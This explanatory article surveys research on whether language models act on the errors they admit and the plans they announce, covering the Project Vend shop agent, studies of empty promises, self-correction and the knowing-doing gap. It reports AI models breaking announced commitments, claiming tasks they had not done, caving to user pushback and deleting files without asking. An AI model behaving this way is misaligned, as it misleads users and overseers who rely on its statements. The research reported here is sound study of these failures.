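# Whether language models act on the errors they admit and the plans they state

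## What a stated commitment is and what it means for it to govern an action

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, and so do the systems that companies use to write code, answer email or place orders. These systems often admit mistakes, lay out plans and promise to act differently next time, but they do not always do what they said they would.

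In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that customers talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes. One employee asked whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius's reply began "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, Claudius announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

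Several explanations fit Claudius's failure to do what it had announced. The full history of the shop was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius kept notes, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the model could still see the announcement when the next customer asked for a code. Anthropic guesses that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes newer models, better prompts, more tools and a second agent in the role of chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive was added, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic gives more of the credit for the shop's recovery to procedures that forced Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from the shop alone why the first announcement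 failed.

### How a model gets from a sentence to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The context therefore includes whatever the model has written so far, along with the operator's instructions and the user's messages.

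Sampling each token involves chance, so a model can continue the same text in different ways. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), a paper on how models search through possible lines of reasoning, describes a single run as a chain in which each new step is added to all the steps before it. Sampling different tokens at any step turns the chain into a tree. For example, after the same earlier steps, an assistant might ask before deleting a folder on one branch and delete it without asking on another.

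Once a model has written "I will ask first," those words are part of its input. People who announce an action often go on to perform it, and a model trained on human text tends to continue the same way, so the sentence usually makes asking more likely, though not certain. Ordinary chat software has no component that stores the sentence as a rule and blocks actions that conflict with it. When the model later chooses what to do, the sentence is one input among many, alongside others such as a customer's plea or an operator's instruction to work fast, and the model's training affects how much each of them matters. If the software has trimmed the sentence from the context by then, the sentence can't directly affect the choice.

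*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as everything the system does between a user's message and handing control back. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured output such as a command to delete a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The model generates the chain of thought token by token, like the rest of its output, and a plan can appear there without the user ever seeing it.

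The software around an agent records its tool calls in an action log, which is separate from the model's account of what it did. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the agent's commentary and its tool calls as distinct parts of a transcript. In an example from Anthropic's guidance on testing agents, a booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A say-do gap is any mismatch between a model's statements about what it does or will do and the actions recorded in the log, whatever its cause.

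### Admissions, plans and promises

A stated commitment is text in which a model admits an error, states a plan or promises an action. The text must come before an action it bears on. Distinguishing these kinds of statement is useful because a model can fail to act on one kind while acting on the others.

An admission is about something already done. When a model replies "You make an excellent point," it concedes that the discount was a bad idea but doesn't say what it will do next. It might have no better pricing policy to put in place, or it might have conceded the point only because a customer raised it.

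For a person, having an intention involves more than being able to recite it. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent with an intention has to find a way to achieve it, rules out other intentions that don't fit with it, and keeps track of whether its attempts succeed. Writing a plan down doesn't ensure that a model will do any of this. For "eliminate the discount codes" to prevent the next discount, the model has to apply the plan when a customer asks for one.

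A promise is made to someone, who may then rely on it. It also presupposes that the speaker can keep it, and Tang and colleagues build their study on that condition. If a chatbot has no scheduler and runs only after a user writes, its answer "I'll remind you at 9 am" is what they call an empty commitment. They gave 293 such requests to four freely downloadable models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something they couldn't do or by claiming they had already done it. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. An empty promise can't govern the promised action, because the action can't happen whether or not the model promises it. Tang and colleagues also exclude remarks like "let me check that" when a tool call follows in the same turn. They treat these as narration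 of a plan and count only commitments that extend beyond the turn.

The difference between plans and promises matters most when the model departs from what it said. Dropping a plan for a better one is often sensible, but someone who relied on a promise needs to be told of the change. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, includes this requirement in its scoring rules. An agent has abandoned an agreement only if its final action departs from what it publicly said and it did not warn, retract or renegotiate. Even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count as a commitment under these rules if it was specific enough for the partner to rely on.

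An agent's private plan can also contradict its public promise within one run. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play economic games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. In the Diner's Dilemma, where a table splits the bill equally and each guest orders a cheap or an expensive meal, GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7% of the time. More than 90% of those departures were already in its private plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, only 4.5% of the model's departures were in its plan. Shi and colleagues caution that the private plan is also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the action.

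*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier paper from the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that nine models departed from announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. The experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the figure measures how models treat promises someone else made in their name, which is somewhat different from whether they act on their own promises.

### Governing as a difference in probability

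A match between statement and action is easy to observe, but it's weak evidence that the statement did anything. The useful comparison is between two probabilities:

P(action | context with the statement) and P(action | context without it).

A statement governs an action if changing or removing the statement would change the probability of the action. The size of that change in probability measures how strongly the statement governs the action, and its sign gives the direction of the effect.

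Suppose an agent that tidies up folders deletes files without asking in 40% of runs, but in only 35% of runs when it has written "I will ask first" beforehand. (The numbers are invented, though several incidents with coding and email agents in 2026 were broadly similar.) Writing the sentence raises the share of runs in which the agent asks by five percentage points, from 60% to 65%. Someone who looks at a single run with the sentence in it will probably see a kept promise, even though the agent asks in most runs without the sentence too.

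A more reckless agent might delete without asking in 90% of runs, but in only 50% after writing the same sentence. Writing the sentence lowers the rate by 40 percentage points, even though the agent still breaks half of its promises. An owner who has just lost a folder would not see that reduction and would reasonably conclude that the promise was worthless.

| | Deletes without asking, no sentence | Deletes without asking, after "I will ask first" | Promises kept | Effect of the sentence |
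|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 40% | 35% | 65% | 5 points |
| Reckless agent | 90% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |

Ranking these agents by the share of promises they keep gives the wrong order for how much their promises affect their actions. A single run can't show that effect, whether the promise is kept or broken. By the usual standards for an experiment (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting it takes roughly 1,500 runs with the sentence and 1,500 without for the cautious agent, and about twenty of each for the reckless one.

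Published experiments often lack the second set of runs. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. The models then faced such a conflict in the same conversation, followed by a message pushing back on their decision. A separate judge model rated the opening commitment as strong or absolute in 100% of runs, and in the standard setup the models went on to break the policy in only 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because every run began with the commitment, we can't tell whether the models complied because of what they had said or would have complied anyway, like the cautious agent in its 60 runs out of 100. Kang and colleagues designed the experiment to test something else, whether an agent stays the same when its operator swaps the underlying model.

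Other comparisons change more than one factor at once. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that positions tend to persist from one turn to the next. One DeepSeek model resisted a manager's order in its second turn 25% of the time after a first turn without pressure, and 95% of the time after it had resisted a manager's verbal pressure in the first. Violations also persisted. The model Kimi corrected itself after a neutral question in 62% of cases, but in only 20% when cost pressure had induced the violation. These results are consistent with a model's earlier text steering its later actions, but the earlier pressure is also still in the context and could explain part of the change.

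Comparing a model's behavior with and without a statement requires defining "without the statement". Deleting the sentence may not be enough, since the model can write the same thing again later. *Thought Branches* (2025), a paper on interpreting chains of thought, handles this by resampling. The experimenter goes back to the point before the sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares the continuations where the content never appears with those where it does. The paper also found that inserting text the model would not have produced itself had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. A promise that an experimenter inserts may therefore influence the model's actions less than one the model produced itself.

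Text in the context can control an action almost completely when it is explicit enough. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had models pick one of six actions based on a short decisive entry, such as a reason or a veto. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the entry and 3.7% without it, with the rest of the context unchanged. The experimenter supplied those entries, and in some of the tests they nearly named the right answer, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined text that models write themselves and found that swapping the reasoning usually swaps the preferred action, though less reliably once the preference is strong. Jia adds that "causal" here refers to what happens when an experimenter alters the text. The same applies to "govern", so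 saying that a promise governed an action makes no claim about whether the model meant it.

### Values reported in another conversation

Some of the best-known research on models that "say one thing and do another" compares their opinions with their choices in hypothetical situations, which is different from testing whether they act on a stated commitment. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which has 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second asks the model to choose between an individual obstacle course and a team challenge as a summer camp counselor. Twelve models gave matching answers between 49% and 76% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, and the lowest scores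 came from small models that are now several years old.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, did something similar with 56 human values, from loyalty to social power, across 12 countries and 11 topics such as work and religion. They asked seven models whether they agreed with a value and, in a separate task, had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The answer and the chosen action didn't match in 14.25% (GPT-4o) to 19.22% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of pairs. These mismatch rates are a better guide than the paper's headline alignment scores, which look much worse, as low as 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The headline scores are F1 scores, which here measure agreement on the rarer "disagree" answers, and Shen and colleagues note that such scores run low when 70% to 80% of answers are "agree".

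In both studies, the model answers the second question without its first answer in the context, so the first answer can't govern the second. A mismatch shows that the model responds differently to abstract and concrete questions, which matters to anyone who uses questionnaires to predict behavior, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores its own commitments. The "deeds" are also multiple-choice answers about imagined situations and involve no tool calls. Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) come closer to the case of the shop in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*. They give a model questionnaires about privacy, helpfulness and data sharing one after another in a single session that keeps the history, so earlier answers can at least influence later ones.

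### Four accounts of the gap

Researchers give four main explanations for why models' actions differ from their statements. The first is that models cannot find their own errors, so an admission mostly repeats the criticism and leaves the model with nothing definite to correct. The second, called the knowing-doing gap, is that the model has the right information but fails to use it when it acts. The third is that models generally act on their conclusions, but the conclusions are wrong. This would be true of Claudius if it had considered the next request afresh and decided that a discount was good business. The fourth is that models write apologies and promises for the listener, because training favored text that people respond well to, and that these statements have little effect on what the model does next.

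## The view that models cannot find their own errors

Admitting an error is much easier than finding one. If a user writes "That's wrong," a model can reply "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" without having located any mistake. The next attempt starts from the same question, with only the old answer and an apology added to the context, and neither identifies the step that failed. On this account, a promise such as "I'll fix the bug" often fails because the model hasn't located the bug.

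A model could still act on its admission, because one that has just conceded a mistake is more likely to give a different answer. The view is only that models are poor at telling which answers need changing and what to change them to.

To test whether models can find their own errors, researchers use intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. If the model first gets feedback on the answer from a test, a tool or a person, the procedure is externally verified refinement, and success doesn't show that the model found the error itself. Some of the early optimism about self-correction came from confusing the two.

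### Two early loops and their feedback

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it, and writes a new draft that acts on the comments, with a separate prompt for each step. The prompt for the second step includes a few examples of good feedback and requests specific comments. The only feedback is the model's own. The loop runs up to four times, with the earlier drafts and comments still in the context.

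Across seven tasks, the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in writing dialogue replies, where GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the math answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When Madaan and colleagues marked the wrong answers for the loop, GPT-3.5's score rose to 68.9%. A model can make most drafts more engaging without finding a specific fault, but to correct a wrong math answer it has to find the error, and the models mostly missed it.

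*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which stays in the agent's memory for the next try. With this loop, GPT-4 solved 91% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 80% without it.

The evaluator often had information that the model lacked. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it reported whether the agent's answer matched the correct one. In a text game about household chores, a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and software ran the code against them.

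Shinn and colleagues also tried the programming loop without the tests, on 50 hard problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 68% with both tests and reflections, and 52% with reflections alone. Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its code already worked, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs.

### Removing the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, retested methods that had shown large gains, this time without using the correct answers to guide the process. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In the earlier version, software compared each answer with the benchmark's correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the new version, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

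| Model and test | First answer | Revision stops when the answer is right | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The stopping rule prevents any right answer from being revised, so accuracy can only rise. It also confirms that each remaining answer is wrong, which helps a lot on a multiple-choice test because it rules out an option. The common-sense questions have five options, so two blind guesses among the other four would correct half of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 corrected 57%, so most of its gain could have come from guessing and having each guess checked against the answer key.

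The size of the harm varied widely by model. Llama 2's accuracy on the math problems fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, depending on the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0%, a difference of one to three questions in a sample of 200, so it is fairer to say that review didn't help GPT-4 Turbo than that it did harm.

Weak first prompts produced other apparent gains. In one Self-Refine task, ChatGPT had to write text containing a long list of given words, and revision raised its coverage of the list from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt stated requirements that the first prompt had left unclear. When the first prompt gave clear instructions, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and the same revision procedure lowered coverage to 75.1%.

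Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found both flaws in several well-known papers. They concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model successfully correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models revise well when given reliable information about what is wrong. Large-scale training for self-correction also helped.

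The objection about weak first prompts also applies to some later work. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a small model, Zephyr-7B, to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell and leveled off, on average within six rounds, but the baseline had received no such instruction. When they added instructions that encouraged toxicity, the model's internal activity immediately shifted toward it, even after several rounds of good instructions. The model seems to have been following its latest instruction more than finding faults in its own writing.

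### GPT-4 as a judge of its own solutions

Much of the hope for self-correction rests on the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this on puzzles where a simple program can check any answer. They had GPT-4 propose a solution, then asked it in a separate query whether the solution was correct. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, they added its criticism to the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

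Self-checking cut GPT-4's success rate from 16% to 2% on graph coloring, where connected points must get different colors, and from 5% to 3% on the Game of 24, where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. But it raised the rate from 40% to 55% on Blocksworld, where the task is planning how to stack blocks.

GPT-4's ability to recognize correct solutions explains much of this. When it judged 500 colorings separately, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its overall accuracy as a judge was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting all 500. Its criticisms often named connections that were not in the graph, so it often began the next attempt with a false diagnosis. On Blocksworld, where the loop helped, it rejected only 15% of correct plans.

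One result from the Game of 24 fits this view less well. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions that equal 24. It calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labeled only 79.1% as correct, so in some cases it rejected an expression even though it had worked out the right value.

### The arithmetic of revision

A model can be fairly good at spotting errors and still lose accuracy by revising. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that revision spoils. The right answers that survive make up *a*(1 − *h*) of the total, and the repaired ones add (1 − *a*)*f*, so

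accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If *a* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.06, a model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly. Revision spoils 48 of the right answers and corrects 40 of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.792. The model is more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still falls because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

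Revision breaks even when the two flows are equal, that is, when *ah* = (1 − *a*)*f*, or

*h* = *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

With the numbers above, that is 0.20 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.05. If the model starts at 95% accuracy and still fixes a fifth of its errors, revision helps only if it spoils less than about 1% of the right answers. Solving for *a* instead shows that revision raises accuracy only while initial accuracy is below *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is about 77% in the first example. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about what it revises. The stopping rule in the 2023 experiments sets *h* to zero, which is why self-correction looked so good in them.

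*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies an equivalent formula to 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Two of the results show how much starting accuracy matters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it started at 89% and so had many more right answers to spoil than errors to fix. On grade-school math, Llama 3.1 8B also fixed 35% of its errors and spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, but it started at 17% and gained 25.5 points. That start is oddly low for a model that normally solves most of these problems, so something probably impaired its first attempts, and the gain is weak evidence that it can find its own errors.

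Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. The worst results were on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a revision on those questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and more forceful instructions to switch answers added more spoiled answers than corrected ones.

### "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer usually doesn't say what is wrong with it. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks and challenged every answer, right or wrong. After a bare "Are you sure?" the models changed 24.8% of their right answers and 36.4% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 8.1 points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?" they changed 54.4% of their right answers, and accuracy fell by 22.9 points.

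Apologies were common too. When the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong, models apologized in 70.3% of conversations and changed their answer in 54.4%, so they did both in at least 24.7%. Laban and colleagues didn't count apologies for right answers separately, but the models gave up 52.2% of their right answers under this challenge. Models could also give up right answers without apologizing. Claude 2 changed 53.4% of its right answers across all the challenges but apologized in only 13.5% of conversations.

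All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had some ability to tell which answers were wrong. But changing a wrong answer helps only if the new answer is right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback, and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. By the break-even formula, pushback like this would help only a model that started below about 25% accuracy.

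Two newer Claude models respond to a challenge in very different ways. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed the same conversations with and without the user's challenge. One task was to track two counters through several rounds of a simple program. Under a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than its right ones. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies showed a fresh calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, 70% to 91% did, and 85% to 94% of those recalculated replies ended on the right answer.

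The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer when the user stated the opposite opinion. It abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When its reply showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Both models ran without separate reasoning before the reply, so the visible calculation was probably most of the reasoning available to Sonnet.

The user's challenge gave neither model any clue about the error. Sonnet produced one by redoing the calculation, which gave it a second result to compare with the first. Admitting an error leaves the next attempt with no new information only if the model stops at the admission.

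### Constraint checking and newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, with no outside feedback. One task was SAT, a logic problem that asks for values that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Their counts give the following values of *f* and *h* for the smaller Claude model and the Gemini Pro models.

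| Task and model | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers spoiled (*h*) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
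| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

On SAT problems, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. A model can check an answer one condition at a time, and each check is simple. A failed condition also shows which values to reconsider, which an apology does not. A correct answer passes every check, so the model has no reason to change it. If the models had been solving the problems again from scratch, they would probably have changed some correct answers to wrong ones, but Haiku changed none.

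Haiku's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much less impressive. It lost 77% of its right answers when it revised, and its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. A model can improve this way by changing its guesses, even if it can't tell which are right. Haiku also revised too readily in the word game Codenames, where it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

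Easy checking can't fully explain the SAT results, since graph colorings are also easy to check and GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct ones. The model must also be able to carry out the check reliably. All five newer models gained on SAT, though the two experiments used different puzzles and procedures, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress. All five also gained significantly on the Extra Hard problems that require a written answer, by at least 1.4 points. On the multiple-choice problems, only two gained significantly, and two others got slightly worse. Huang and colleagues had suggested that multiple-choice results can suffer because the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to reconsider can push the model toward one of them.

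These results contradict the broad claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning without outside help. They go somewhat beyond Kamoi and colleagues' exception for easily checked tasks, although Stav and colleagues found larger gains on problems that are easier to verify. The results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. In the 2023 experiments, a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2% on grade-school math, while nine answers from models debating one another scored 83.0%. Stav and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison.

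The strongest reasoning models gain little from rechecking their answers. On the multiple-choice problems, Gemini 3 Pro changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, close to the rate of about 4.8% that would have erased its gains. Its net gain of one point was not statistically significant. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a smaller open model in Zhang's study, corrected 27 math answers and made 31 right ones wrong, though a length limit had cut off about half of its initial reasoning. Reasoning models often check their work before they answer, so the errors that remain have already escaped one check, and there are fewer left for a second check to catch.

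How often a model reports an error does not reliably show whether it can find one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. A high detection rate may also mean only that a model rejects almost everything. GPT-4 caught 93.5% of the wrong graph colorings, but it rejected almost every coloring it checked.

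Signals inside the model may be more informative than its statements. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found an internal confidence signal distinct from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The signal predicted which errors the model could correct, while measures based on the model's outward behavior did not. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal when they backtrack partway through a problem. So at least sometimes, a model that can't say what went wrong still contains information about its error.

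## The view that models know what to do and fail to do it

On the second account, the knowing-doing gap, a model has the information it needs but doesn't use it. That information can be in its general knowledge, the reasoning it has just written or its internal computations. An agent with this gap could promise to ask before deleting files, repeat the promise accurately when questioned, and still delete a folder without asking.

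If a model has the information it needs but isn't using it, a cue that adds almost no information, such as telling it to look again, could be enough to make it act correctly. If the first account is right and the model can't find its errors, that cue won't help much.

### What models know when someone asks

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to use the term "knowing-doing gap" for language models. The researchers had models play six games, from simple navigation puzzles to NetHack, a dungeon game that people take years to master. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it called rotten food very dangerous when asked. Models also tended to leave the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game.

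Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about NetHack mistakes and compared the answers with how the models played. All seven recognized that eating rotten food is a bad idea, but five ate it anyway. Leaving the dungeon is weaker evidence of a gap between knowledge and action, because only two of the six models that made this mistake had concluded in their answers that a player should avoid it. Gemini 1.5 Flash was wrong about the dangers of overeating but still avoided it.

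Even the rotten food example doesn't show that the models had the right choice available when they acted. They gave their answers in a separate conversation, so those answers could not guide their moves. During play, the prompt asked only for the next action, which left most of the models no room to reason. A model can also know that rotten food is dangerous without recognizing when food is rotten. NetHack doesn't display the age of a corpse, and the models could see only their last 16 observations.

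Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested models on 1,076 tasks. Some need an outside tool, such as a live weather service. Others, such as translation, need none, and the rest combine the two. In one run, the model listed the tools it would need without carrying out the task. In another, it worked freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it called. They scored each list by dividing the number of tools it shared with the correct list by the number that appeared on at least one of the two lists. When a task needed no tool, the model scored only if its list was empty.

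| Model | Tool needed: names the right tools | Tool needed: calls the right tools | No tool needed: names none | No tool needed: calls none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 98.7% | 57.3% | 8.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 97.7% | 97.2% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 98.9% | 92.6% | 29.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 98.4% | 96.2% | 44.7% | 14.5% |
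| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% | 58.5% |

Without thinking, Qwen3-235B nearly always named the right tools for tasks that needed them but often failed to call them. With thinking, which lets it write a chain of thought first, the gap between naming and calling shrank from 41 points to less than one. The last two columns weaken both results. Without thinking, the model also asked for a tool on 92% of the tasks that needed none, so its 98.7% on tasks that needed them partly reflects a habit of asking for tools. With thinking, it called unnecessary tools on 81% of the tasks that needed none, up from 55%, so part of the improvement may come from calling tools more readily in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

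Reasoning before acting doesn't reliably close the gap either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 98.6% for naming the right tools and 55.9% for calling them. GPT-5 is better evidence of a real gap than the Qwen model, because it could distinguish tasks that needed a tool from tasks that didn't. It correctly said no tool was necessary for 94% of the tasks that needed none, but then called at least one tool on 41% of them.

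### Correct calculations followed by wrong choices

A stricter test has the model work out the right choice immediately before it acts, so that the answer is in its context. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) does this with a bandit task, in which the model chooses among several buttons, each with an unknown average payout. It has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. It may never discover a better button if it always presses the best one so far, but trying others uses up presses on bad ones.

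A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It gives each button a score,

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses. It is infinite for a button nobody has pressed, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

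Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 games. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even when the exact numbers were off. By that standard, 87% of the calculations were correct. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

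By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the right one only while some button remains untried, so every case in the 58% is a failure to try a new button. When Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start, the 27B model played almost as well as UCB. Without that help, it tried fewer than half of 20 buttons in 50 presses. When the context of the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, contained many repetitions of one action, the model chose that action again up to 96% of the time, even when another had given higher rewards.

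In this experiment, the model may go wrong in drawing its conclusion rather than in acting on it. In the paper's example response, the model gives the blue button a score of 1.17, the green button 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity, and remarks, "We'll explore these later". It then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. The scoring counts this as knowing without doing because the response includes the infinite scores. But the model acted on its stated conclusion, which contradicted its own numbers. Schmied and colleagues don't report how often the written conclusion named the right button. If it rarely did, the experiment supports the third account, on which models act on wrong conclusions, at least as well as it supports this one.

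Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. A model wrote a chain of thought and chose a button, and training made reasoning and choices more likely when they earned more reward. After training, the 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. In short histories, the share of its choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The same method raised the 2B model's average score at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. These results are evidence that the trained models explore more and play better. Schmied and colleagues also conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the untrained 27B model.

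Business decisions are harder to judge than choices in a bandit game, where anyone can calculate the right action. A bad business result can come from misreading the situation or from responding badly to it. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures the two separately in a simulation where an agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. The agent has to infer six conditions that drive its costs, such as demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, from noisy weekly reports. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and every unit of missed demand costs $20. The agent must write a rationale for each order, and a grading model records which problems the agent names.

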